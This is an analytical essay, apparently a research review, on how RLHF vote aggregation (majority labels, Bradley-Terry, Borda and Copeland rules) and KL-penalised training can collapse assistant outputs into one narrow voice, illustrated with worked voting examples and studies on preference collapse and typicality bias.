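Research on creative writing offers more direct evidence about taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) used five datasets to model each reader's judgments individually, based on measurable features of the texts. It then grouped readers by which features best predicted their choices. Most lay readers fell into one group and most literary critics and other experts into the other, although the grouping used no information about their backgrounds. Literature students were spread across both.

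Readers with similar backgrounds ended up in the same groups, which careless or indifferent voting would not explain. This is good evidence that people have real, differing tastes in prose. However, the readers in each dataset judged a different collection of texts, so some of the difference between the groups may come from what they read or how researchers questioned them. The study also did not test whether a person's taste lasts from one month to the next.

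### Experts and lay readers

An expert who disagrees with most readers may have different taste or may be a better judge. Training data can contain the same ambiguity. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two of the four raters for each MultiPref pair were crowdworkers and two were experts who had passed a screening. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, though this did not show in rankings of a small number of models. A two-to-two split may therefore be between experts and crowdworkers, but a majority label gives every vote the same weight.

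Suppose an editor rejects the ornate note to Sam because "a heavy heart" is a cliché, while most lay raters enjoy it. If they would agree with her once she pointed out the cliché, she noticed a fault they had missed, but if they see the cliché and still like the note, her taste differs from theirs. The literature students' judgments fall between those of the editors and the lay raters, but this doesn't settle which case is more common, because a literature course could teach people to notice faults, to enjoy different things, or both.

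Another test is whether lay readers tire of ornate notes after reading fifty of them. An editor who has read thousands of manuscripts may already know which habits become tiresome. If the lay readers did tire of the notes, the editor's vote would have predicted their later preferences better than their own first votes did, and a developer would have good reason to give her vote more weight. If they still enjoyed the notes, giving her vote more weight would only replace a popular taste with a rarer one.

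## What majority vote and Bradley-Terry reward when raters disagree

Even if raters' tastes really do differ in lasting ways, the argument about blandness also needs its second premise, that the usual ways of combining votes rank compromise answers above divisive ones. This is a claim about how voting rules behave, so small worked examples can test it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 raters compare the three notes in every pair, each voting by a fixed ranking. Forty-five rank the ornate note (A) first, the plain note (B) second and the comic note (C) last. Forty rank them C, B, A, and the other 15 rank them B, A, C.

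The plain note beats A by 55 votes to 45 and C by 60 to 40, although only 15 of the 100 raters like it best. Its Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The average of 0.55 and 0.60 is 0.575. A scores 0.525 and C scores 0.40.

### Why Bradley-Terry ranks answers by Borda score

Under ideal conditions, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers in the same order as their Borda scores. These conditions are that the developer knows what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, compares all pairs equally often, and can set each answer's score independently of the others.

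Training adjusts the scores until no small change would make the recorded votes more probable. Consider what happens if A's score rises slightly. Votes for A become more probable and votes against it less so. With the logistic formula, the net improvement in fit is proportional to

(A's actual vote share − A's predicted vote share), added up over all A's opponents.

If this sum is positive, a higher score for A would fit the votes better, and if it is negative, a lower score would. At the best fit, the sum is zero for every answer, so each answer's predicted average vote share equals its actual average vote share, which is its Borda score.

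The remaining step is to show that a higher score always goes with a higher predicted share. Count each answer as tying with itself, which adds the same half-win to every total and leaves the order unchanged. All answers now face the same list of opponents, and an answer with score s has a predicted share of

the average, over every answer z, of 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − s(z)))).

This formula is the same for every answer and increases with s, so ranking answers by s gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. For the 100 raters above, the best fit puts B about 0.14 ahead of A and A about 0.34 ahead of C.

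Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, but like Zermelo they assumed that votes follow their formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for AI training, where the data combine votes from people with different tastes. They also added a small penalty on large scores, because a unanimous vote can otherwise push a score up without limit, and the proof still works with this penalty.

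*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) explains why the theorem is consistent with Bradley-Terry following the majority on any single pair considered alone. With only two answers, the Borda winner is also the majority's choice. With three or more, one set of scores has to fit all the votes at once, and the best overall fit can rank the loser of a particular contest above its winner.

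### What changes with majority labels

If the developer keeps only majority labels, the data for these 100 raters shrink to three verdicts: B beats A, B beats C, and A beats C. The proof still applies, but every vote share is now either 0 or 1, so B's average share is 1, A's is 0.5 and C's is 0. Averaging zeros and ones amounts to counting the contests each answer wins, which is the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

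An answer that beats every other answer by a majority always comes first under the Copeland rule, but it can lose under Borda. Xiao and colleagues point out that in practice a single rater usually judges each pair. The share of raters who prefer a given answer in a pair is then 0 or 1, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by how many pairs they win, as Copeland does. They suggest this helps explain why preference training works well despite Borda's failings.

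This defence has a weakness, because a win in such data is only one person's vote. If 55% of people prefer A to B, a randomly chosen rater will still pick B 45% of the time. Training data with thousands of similar notes will contain both verdicts in roughly those proportions, so the reward model's ranking of the voices will move back towards Borda. Small panels barely change this, since a panel of three will have a majority for A only about 57% of the time. The Copeland result therefore describes majority labels from large panels much better than those from the small panels that developers normally use.

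### Three populations of raters

In the first population, both rules pick the compromise answer. Two other sets of rankings give different results.

| Raters' rankings | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Winner with majority labels | Winner with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% A, B, C; 40% C, B, A; 15% B, A, C | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.40 | B | B |
| 55% A, B, C; 45% C, B, A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A | A |
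| 55% A, B, C; 45% B, C, A | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | A | B |

The second population has two camps with exactly opposite tastes, and the ornate note wins under both rules. Every rater places B above one note and below the other, so B's Borda score is 0.50 whatever the size of the camps, and the larger camp's favourite always scores higher. With two opposed camps, both rules therefore select the larger camp's distinctive note over the compromise, and the smaller camp gets the note it likes least.

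The compromise, B, needs some raters who rank it first, but perhaps only a few. If 1% of raters rank the notes B, A, C and the two camps divide the rest equally, B wins with a Borda score of 0.505, against 0.50 for A and 0.495 for C. In the first population, a less extreme case, neither camp has a majority, so the 15 raters who like plain notes decide B's contests against both A and C.

In the third population, the minority likes plain notes best but would rather read a joke than a paragraph about lamb shanks. A beats each of the other notes by 55 to 45, so majority labels from large panels put it first. Bradley-Terry puts B first because every rater prefers B to C. The best fit places B about 0.53 ahead of A, which predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. A smaller lead would fit that pair better but worsen the overall fit.

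*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue is the majority's favourite, but Borda picks red by seven points to six. If green were not an option, blue would win. The comic note has the same effect as green in the third population. Nobody likes it best, but without it A would beat B by 55 to 45.

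With majority labels from small panels, B would still win here, as it would with Bradley-Terry trained on every vote. Suppose a reward model learns one score for each voice from many requests on which raters split this way. A overtakes B only if each panel has at least 19 raters, because smaller panels too often record a majority for B by chance. Panels in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets had at most five raters.

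So premise 2 is true of some populations and false of others. Developers can rarely tell from the split votes in existing datasets which kind they have, because few people rank several versions of the same answer. If most of a rater pool are lay readers who share a clear favourite, as the research on creative writing suggests they might, the pool resembles the second population. The winner is then the voice that most lay readers like best, which might be bland only if they enjoy bland prose.

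### How much raters like each answer

A vote shows which note someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose that in the first population a favourite note is worth 1 to a reader, a second choice 0.2 and a last choice 0. The average values are then:

- A: 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.48
- B: 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32
- C: 0.40 × 1 = 0.40

B wins under both rules, but on average readers get less from it than from either of the others. Most raters who ranked B second found it only slightly better than the note they liked least. If a second choice were worth 0.8, the votes would be the same, but B would have the highest average by a wide margin. B's average overtakes the others when a second choice is worth about 0.43.

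Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a rater's contribution to an answer's Borda score is the answer's position in that rater's own ranking, so a rater who strongly prefers an answer can do no more than rank it first. They also prove that when raters always choose the answer they value more, no method can reliably recover average values from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data.

In their simulation, each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth its own number to everyone. From 0.8 up, options are divisive, because a hidden factor, such as the rater's taste, makes each one worth twice its number half of the time and nothing the other half. The average value therefore keeps rising smoothly, but the Borda score drops from 0.90 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it. The scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit closely followed the Borda scores. This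 is good evidence that Bradley-Terry can mark down an option for being divisive even when its average value is high. But the simulation uses numbers instead of prose, and the disagreement is severe, since half of the verdicts on a divisive option treat it as worthless.

All these raters have firm preferences even between options they hardly distinguish. Real people are often less decisive, and this changes the result. Suppose that raters in the first population always recognise their favourite note but choose their second choice over their last only 75% of the time. The Borda scores become 0.556 for A, 0.475 for C and 0.469 for B, which puts the notes in the same order as their average values, with the compromise, B, last. If raters always recognise their favourite, B wins only when they choose their second choice over their last at least 91% of the time.

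Noise helps here because raters are least consistent when they care least, so their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If they made mistakes equally often in every comparison, noise would not change the ranking. Noise also adds a condition to the argument about blandness, because a compromise answer gains its full advantage only if raters reliably prefer it to the answer they dislike, which is more likely when they think it is good.

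Halpern and colleagues report a more general result, that the worst possible loss of average value from choosing the Borda winner grows as raters respond more sharply to small differences. Part of this loss comes from the data, because any rule that uses only one comparison per rater can suffer a loss that grows in the same way. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that preference training can nevertheless produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, provided that raters compare answers drawn from the same distribution as the model's own answers before this training. When the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is fairly moderate unless the difference is extreme. A compromise can therefore lose as much average value as the one in the first population, but such a loss need not be typical.

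### What "median" means

The idea that preference training aims at the median reader has an exact meaning in voting theory, which comes from a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. The theorem applies when the options lie along a single line and each voter has a favourite point on that line, liking options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median voter is the one with as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other, and Black proved that no option can beat the median voter's favourite in a majority vote.

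The notes can be ordered from ornate to blunt, with the plain note in the middle. In the first population, the 45 raters at the ornate end like A best and the next 15 like B best. The median of the 100 raters is among those 15, so B wins. In the second population, 55 raters like A best, so the median rater loves ornate prose and A wins. The median rater can have a strong and distinctive taste, and under Black's theorem the middle of the scale wins only if the median rater is there.

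The third population also meets Black's conditions. Its median rater likes A best and A wins a majority vote, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first. A developer who trains on every vote is therefore not following the median rater, even when there is one.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists single-peaked preferences as one way to escape the general impossibility results about voting. Such preferences may be realistic for a single trait such as length, since someone who wants 100 words probably likes 200 better than 400. But people who compare whole answers care about several traits at once. One rater might want something short and funny, another something long and warm, and a third might care only about headings. A single scale from ornate to blunt couldn't represent all these tastes.

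When raters disagree, there may be no majority winner. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Each answer wins one contest and has a Borda score of 0.50, so neither majority vote nor Bradley-Terry gives a reason to choose one over the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance events in training would probably still give one answer a slightly higher score. The resulting voice would seem to reflect the whole group's preference even though it was chosen by chance.

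### Whether compromise is a fault

*Majority Judgment*, a 2010 book on voting by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, criticises Borda for favouring bland answers, as Halpern and colleagues report. The criticism fits the first population well, because B wins there even though very few raters are enthusiastic about it.

But Borda's tendency to favor compromises can also be a reason to use it. In the first population, 40% of readers like A least and the other 60% like C least, so only B avoids giving anyone their least favorite note. With the values used earlier, B has the lowest average but the best worst case, since every reader gets at least 0.2.

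Halpern and colleagues illustrate the fairness argument with two answers that have the same average value. One is worth 2 to every reader, and the other is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Someone who cares only about the average would be indifferent. Someone who multiplies readers' values together, a common way to give weight to badly served readers, would choose the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

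Whether this justifies a bland note depends on how much the alternatives bother the people who dislike them, which pairwise votes don't measure. If the boiled sock would offend Sam, a company that can offer only one voice has good reason to avoid it. If most people would just roll their eyes, the company is giving up a lot of pleasure to prevent a little annoyance.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also harm a minority, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' votes makes the assistant mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences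 could be dangerous if it means catering to the most extreme group. The stakes are usually lower for style, but a developer who did this would still have to decide whether the people who feel most strongly about jokes should set the tone for everyone.

### How the choice of candidates affects the winner

A Borda score measures an answer against the other answers that raters see, so it depends on which answers those are. In the first two populations, the winner is the same whatever the mix of notes. In the third, the mix decides the result. If comic notes make up a share c of all the candidates, A's lead over B is

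0.05 − 0.5 × c.

With the same raters and the same tastes, B wins easily when c is one-third, as in the earlier calculation, but A wins when comic notes are less than a tenth of the candidates.

A language model usually writes the candidates, and its answers to one request tend to resemble one another. A developer learns little more about raters' tastes from ten nearly identical plain notes than from one, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit counts all ten.

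Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-duplicate of one answer can substantially change the scores in a standard fit. In their demonstration, GPT-4o mini answered the request "Describe Paris" and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model at first gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest. When they gave less weight to answers that resembled others, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores.

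The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is. The case also gives no general reason to expect blandness. If a model already writes mostly plain notes, comic ones will be rare, and in the third population that would help the ornate note. Near-duplicates make the result depend on the model's existing habits, which can help or hurt a compromise answer.

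### From the theorem to real reward models

The Borda theorem assumes that every answer has its own score and that raters have compared it with all the others. Normal practice is far from this, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. On a public chatbot leaderboard, people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model's score is based on thousands of votes. In training data for assistants, by contrast, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate the answer's score from features shared with other answers, such as length or ornament.

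Relying on shared features can reverse the ranking. Suppose a simple reward model measures only ornament and multiplies it by a fixed weight. Note A has an ornament level of 1, B has 0 and C has −1. Whatever the weight, B, the compromise, scores between the other two or ties with them, so it can never win outright. For the first population, the best weight is about 0.17, so A comes first, although B wins under both voting rules. A note even more ornate than A would score higher still.

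This is one way assistants could come to overuse a feature that raters like slightly on average, such as the corrective contrast, and it makes their style less bland.

Real reward models are far more flexible than this one. A large network could learn that a little ornament is better than either none or a lot, if the comparisons showed it. But flexibility does not guarantee that the voting theory will hold. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that reward models which add up fixed features with adjustable weights can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues report that later work has extended this failure to richer kinds of reward model. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adds that some standards for voting rules have no clear equivalent here. For example, the standard that an option most voters rank first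 should win is hard to apply because a reward model scores answers and does not choose a single winner.

Most of the evidence from real reward models concerns something other than voice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on requests designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both sets of votes 25%. Conflicting votes can therefore leave a reward model between two standards. But these raters disagreed because they had different instructions, and raters with different tastes in prose might produce a different result.

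*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, links preference aggregation to blandness most directly. It predicts that Borda scoring will produce models that feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training, but it does not test the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers that divided raters, but they measured the models' confidence in a winner, not whether the less divisive answer tended to win.

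A direct test would have the same people rate many notes written in different voices. Researchers could then find pairs of notes with the same average rating where only one note divided readers, and check which one a reward model scored higher. None of these studies did this, so their support for premise 2 in real assistants is indirect. The ratings would also show whether readers liked the plain notes or merely tolerated them.

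## How a narrow preference becomes nearly every answer

A ranking of voices does not determine how often an assistant uses each one. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the ornate version of the note to Sam over the plain one, an assistant could reflect that by writing ornate notes 55% of the time. Premise 3 of the argument about blandness is that training instead makes the slightly preferred voice appear in almost every answer. The mathematics supports this for the penalties that developers commonly use, but the experimental results are mixed.

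### What penalised training aims for

Reinforcement learning looks for the mix of answers with the highest average score, minus β times the distance from the starting model. Suppose we move a little probability from one answer to another. The average score changes by the gap between their scores. The penalty changes too, because the further an answer's probability has already risen, the more it costs to raise it again. At the best mix, no such move helps, which means that

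score − β × log(new probability / old probability)

is the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum. Halpern and colleagues write β the other way up, so a larger value in their survey means a weaker penalty.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds in the vote. For two voices, the formula therefore becomes

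new odds = old odds × (vote odds)^(1/β).

A vote of 55 to 45 gives a score gap of about 0.20 and odds of 1.22 to 1. If both voices start equally likely and β is 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which is about 7.4 to 1. The favoured voice then appears in 88% of answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as between 0.01 and 0.1.

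| Raters' votes | Favoured voice's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 55 to 45, each label the majority of five random raters | 59% | 98% | 99.95% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Majority labels make the sharpening worse. The majority of a panel of five random raters prefers the more popular voice about 59% of the time, so the reward model learns a larger gap than it would from single raters' labels, and training then multiplies that gap.

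Real reward models can overstate how much raters prefer one answer over another, even when developers keep every vote. In the study of divided raters described earlier, a model was trained on individual MultiPref votes. On pairs where each answer had raters who strongly preferred it, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 69% chance of winning. If both answers started equally likely, training on that prediction at β = 0.1 would give the higher-scored answer 99.97% of the output.

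The same step affects single words and habits such as the corrective contrast. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training would make a model use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people hardly care which it uses. People must prefer one word at least slightly, since two words with exactly equal scores keep their old odds. But at β = 0.01, a vote of 52 to 48 is enough to give the favoured word a 99.97% share.

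In the previous section's first population, the plain note (B) has the highest Bradley-Terry score, although only 15% of raters like it best. If all three notes start equally likely and β is 0.1, 79% of answers are B and 20% are the ornate note (A). Less than 1% are the comic note (C), although 40% of raters like it best.

### Why a fair score has the same problem

This step is separate from how developers combine votes. Suppose a company could measure how much each reader in that population enjoyed each note, and used the averages as scores so that everyone's enjoyment counted equally. With the values used earlier, the ornate note would come first and the compromise last. But at β = 0.02, the ornate note would still make up 98% of answers.

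The raters don't need to disagree, either. If all 100 were nearly indifferent and each chose the ornate note 55% of the time, training would produce the same 88% share as it does with two opposed camps.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper shows that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, a 51% majority would get its preferred answer every time.

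Their main explanation, though, concerns the starting model and applies even at β = 1. The formula multiplies each answer's score by its old probability, so a voice the starting model almost never uses stays rare however raters vote. When the researchers compared random pairs of answers from small Llama and OPT models, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

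Those figures may exaggerate the bias between voices. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one, as Xiao and colleagues point out. A voice also covers many possible texts, so the chance of getting a comic note is the combined probability of all comic notes, which could be substantial even if each one is very unlikely.

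The formula also describes training carried through to its optimum, but developers may stop sooner. Xiao and colleagues say that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping to limit these biases. Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between its original behavior and the target, but doesn't change the target.

### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective itself often leads to diversity collapse, so better optimization would not prevent it. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a score gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. The target distribution then puts nearly all the probability on one kind of answer.

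A single peak can also appear when several answers have equal scores, as correct answers to a mathematics problem often do. Training then keeps the starting model's odds between them, whatever the value of β, so an answer that was a thousand times as likely as another remains a thousand times as likely.

To test this, the researchers trained a small Qwen model to write either "1" or "2" and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts that the model would keep its original odds, so unless those were already extreme, the training process must have narrowed the output further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason, predicting that when β is small, a model that cannot reproduce the ideal target will move towards a few high-scoring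 answers instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good answers that the starting model seldom gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely. If all three notes to Sam counted as good, each would appear a third of the time. In the number test, many runs with this change produced "1" and "2" almost equally often. But for open-ended chat, the method counts an answer as good if its score is near the top of its batch. A comic note that a minority loves could still have too low a combined score to qualify.

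Some rewards give the penalised target two peaks instead of one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs such a reward by favouring outputs that the starting model produces too rarely and marking down those it produces too often. Ordinary comparisons don't supply this kind of reward, because a rater choosing between two notes doesn't know how often the model writes each kind.

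### Separating the penalty's two roles

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the pursuit of the highest average score, which the penalty opposes. The second account explains what drives the collapse, since removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. But Slocum and colleagues explain why developers can't just strengthen the penalty. It encourages a wide spread of answers but also discourages answers that the starting model would rarely write, so a larger β gives more variety but also keeps the model closer to its original behavior.

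Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each role its own weight. One weight, α, rewards variety, and β now only discourages unlikely text. The optimum becomes proportional to

(old probability)^(β/α) × exp(score / α).

Ordinary training is the special case where α equals β. When α = 1, two voices that start equally likely appear in proportion to their votes, so a 55 to 45 vote gives shares of 55% and 45%.

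With three notes, α = 1 gives B 40% of answers, A 35% and C 25% in the first population. The comic voice still appears, but the plain note remains the most common although few raters like it best, so this is not the same as giving everyone their favourite.

The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using Anthropic's public preference data. They kept β at 0.1, varied α, and collected 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They compared the results with ordinary DPO at higher sampling temperatures, which increase variety by making less likely words more common. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairs of measures. It also beat several more careful sampling methods on six of the nine.

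When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, a model trained with ordinary DPO often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Raising the temperature varied the stories but soon produced strings of nonsense, because temperature changes the odds at every word. The new method in effect changes the odds of whole answers, so the stories lose coherence more slowly.

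It still loses quality, and the best results came from values of α well below 1. The formula suggests one reason. If a garbled note starts out a million times less likely than a good one, α = 1 and β = 0.1 reduce that disadvantage to a factor of about four. Only a low score would then keep the model from producing it, and reward models may score garbled text inaccurately.

Xiao and colleagues encountered this problem with a method that rewards variety and drops the comparison with the starting model. The method produced such unnatural text that a standard measure of unpredictability rose from about 7 to more than 2,300 on one small model. They then restricted the variety bonus to text to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between the trained models' and the reward model's preferences over pairs of answers by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41%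 for OPT-1.3B.

But the models corrected to match those preferences gave less varied answers than models with the ordinary penalty. Their entropy, a standard measure of variety, was lower in all 18 reported settings.

Slocum and colleagues give another reason not to aim for proportional shares. Raters disagreed on about 37% of the comparisons in their training data, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Where it is, sharpening works like a majority vote and removes mistakes. If 20% of raters choose a worse answer out of carelessness, nobody benefits when the assistant gives that answer a fifth of the time. Whether sharpening is a fault therefore depends on how many split judgments reflect taste rather than error, and α is the same for both.

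### How much variety survives

A stronger penalty should preserve more variety. In small simulations, GX-Chen and colleagues found that it did, but it also produced more low-scoring answers. Results from language models are less clear. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased entropy by 14% in Llama-2-7B but had no consistent effect in OPT-1.3B.

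*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a penalty prevents complete collapse, because every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. But some answers can still become very rare. After a vote of 80 to 20 at β = 0.1, the model gives the minority's preferred answer about once in a million responses.

Actual training often narrows answers less than these calculations imply. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model in two ordinary ways, the average number of distinct answers to a creative request fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one and 3.88 with the other, both well within the margin of error. The answers became somewhat more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human feedback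 made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of answers to instructions.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only distinct answers of acceptable quality, because variety has little value if the extra answers are bad. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. A program counted if it ran without errors, and two programs were distinct if they produced different outputs. Models trained on preferences produced more distinct working programs than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning.

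However, among the working programs alone, those from preference-trained models were more often duplicates. These models had produced more distinct programs because more of their programs worked. Similarly, on 100 creative-writing prompts, preference training improved a measure that combined quality with difference, but an AI judge found the stories more alike in concept and theme, even though their wording was more varied.

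For someone who wants 32 working programs, the gain in quality may matter more than the duplicates. That gain does less to address the complaint about house style, because nearly every short note from a current assistant is already competent, and readers mainly notice how similar the notes are.

### What the penalty cannot decide

Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers most, relative to where they started. Halpern and colleagues note that these gains follow the Borda order under the ideal conditions described earlier. In the population with 55 ornate-lovers and 45 comic-lovers, A has the highest score. If the three notes start equally likely, A makes up about 75% of answers at β = 0.1 and 93% at β = 0.05. The assistant's voice would be narrow but ornate. Training would amplify a shared liking for familiar text in the same way.

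The calculation also applies to each request separately. Raters who compared answers to requests for a funny note probably preferred the comic ones, so training would make comedy the usual response to such requests. A user who asks for a funny note might still keep getting the same joke.

The value of β determines how far the scores can overcome the starting model's habits. Suppose that before preference training, an assistant writes plain notes 90% of the time and ornate ones 10%, and raters prefer ornate notes by 55 to 45. After training, the share of ornate notes would be 86% at β = 0.05, 45% at β = 0.1, and 23% at β = 0.2. A stronger penalty can therefore keep an assistant's notes mostly plain even when most raters prefer ornate ones.

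## The rival account: raters share a liking for familiar prose

Training can turn a small lead in the votes into a large lead in the output whether or not raters have opposed tastes, so the small lead might come from a taste they share. If nearly everyone slightly prefers familiar, predictable text, the plain note to Sam wins without any compromise between people who love ornament and people who love jokes. This tendency to prefer familiar text when quality is otherwise equal is called typicality bias.

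The main evidence for this account comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2026. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied divided raters.) The paper describes typicality bias, the raters' liking for familiar prose, as a basic cause of diversity collapse that would remain even if the reward model and the optimization were perfect. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more votes would not remove the bias either, because a larger sample of people who share a bias would still have it.

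### Why people might prefer the familiar

The hypothesis draws on several findings in psychology. In 1968, Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. Research on processing fluency finds that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. A rater can read the plain note without pausing, but has to work out how a boiled sock relates to dinner. People also tend to examine information less critically when it fits what they already expect.

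These findings make the bias plausible, but mere exposure fits the complaints about house style less well than processing fluency does. It is easy to believe that processing fluency would lead raters to favour clear text over difficult text. Mere exposure implies that readers should like AI habits more as they encounter them more often, but many readers find them more irritating over time. For mere exposure to fit the complaints, its effect would have to fade or reverse after heavy repetition.

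### Measuring the bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measure how familiar a text is by the probability that a base model gives it, which is higher for typical text. They then write the score that a reward model learns as

score = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer),

plus a term that is the same for every answer to a request. If α is zero, raters give no credit for familiarity. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers scores higher.

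To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings. The more predictable answer in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured predictability with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

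This effect is modest. If one of two equally correct answers is more predictable by one standard deviation of the differences in these pairs, it gets the higher rating about 59% of the time. The estimates fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

The estimates are precise, but it is less clear what they measure. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation, completeness and tone. A well-organised answer is often easier to predict, and a rater who prefers it for its organisation is recognising quality. Length may also confound the estimates. The researchers measured predictability as an average per token (a word or part of a word), and language models usually predict later parts of a text more easily because they have more context. A long answer may therefore look more typical, and raters often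 favour long answers anyway. HelpSteer contains ratings for coherence and verbosity, so researchers could check how much of α remains after matching on those too.

In a broader check, the researchers gave five base models 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer 56–62% of the time in three datasets and 52–56% of the time in the fourth, which consists of human judgments of summaries. All rates are above chance, but the researchers did not match the answers in each pair for quality. Good answers may be more probable than bad ones, so this check is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer estimate.

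### How a slight liking could sharpen a model

Under the previous section's formula, training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results. If the score includes α × log(old probability), that part becomes the old probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the old probability gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

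Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, so answers that were already common become more likely and rarer ones less likely. When several answers are equally good, as often happens in creative writing, typicality determines which ones become more likely.

Suppose the three notes to Sam are equally good, and the starting model writes the plain note 50% of the time, the ornate one 30% and the comic one 20%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. After training, the plain note makes up 97% of answers, the ornate one 3% and the comic one 0.2%, even if no rater dislikes jokes.

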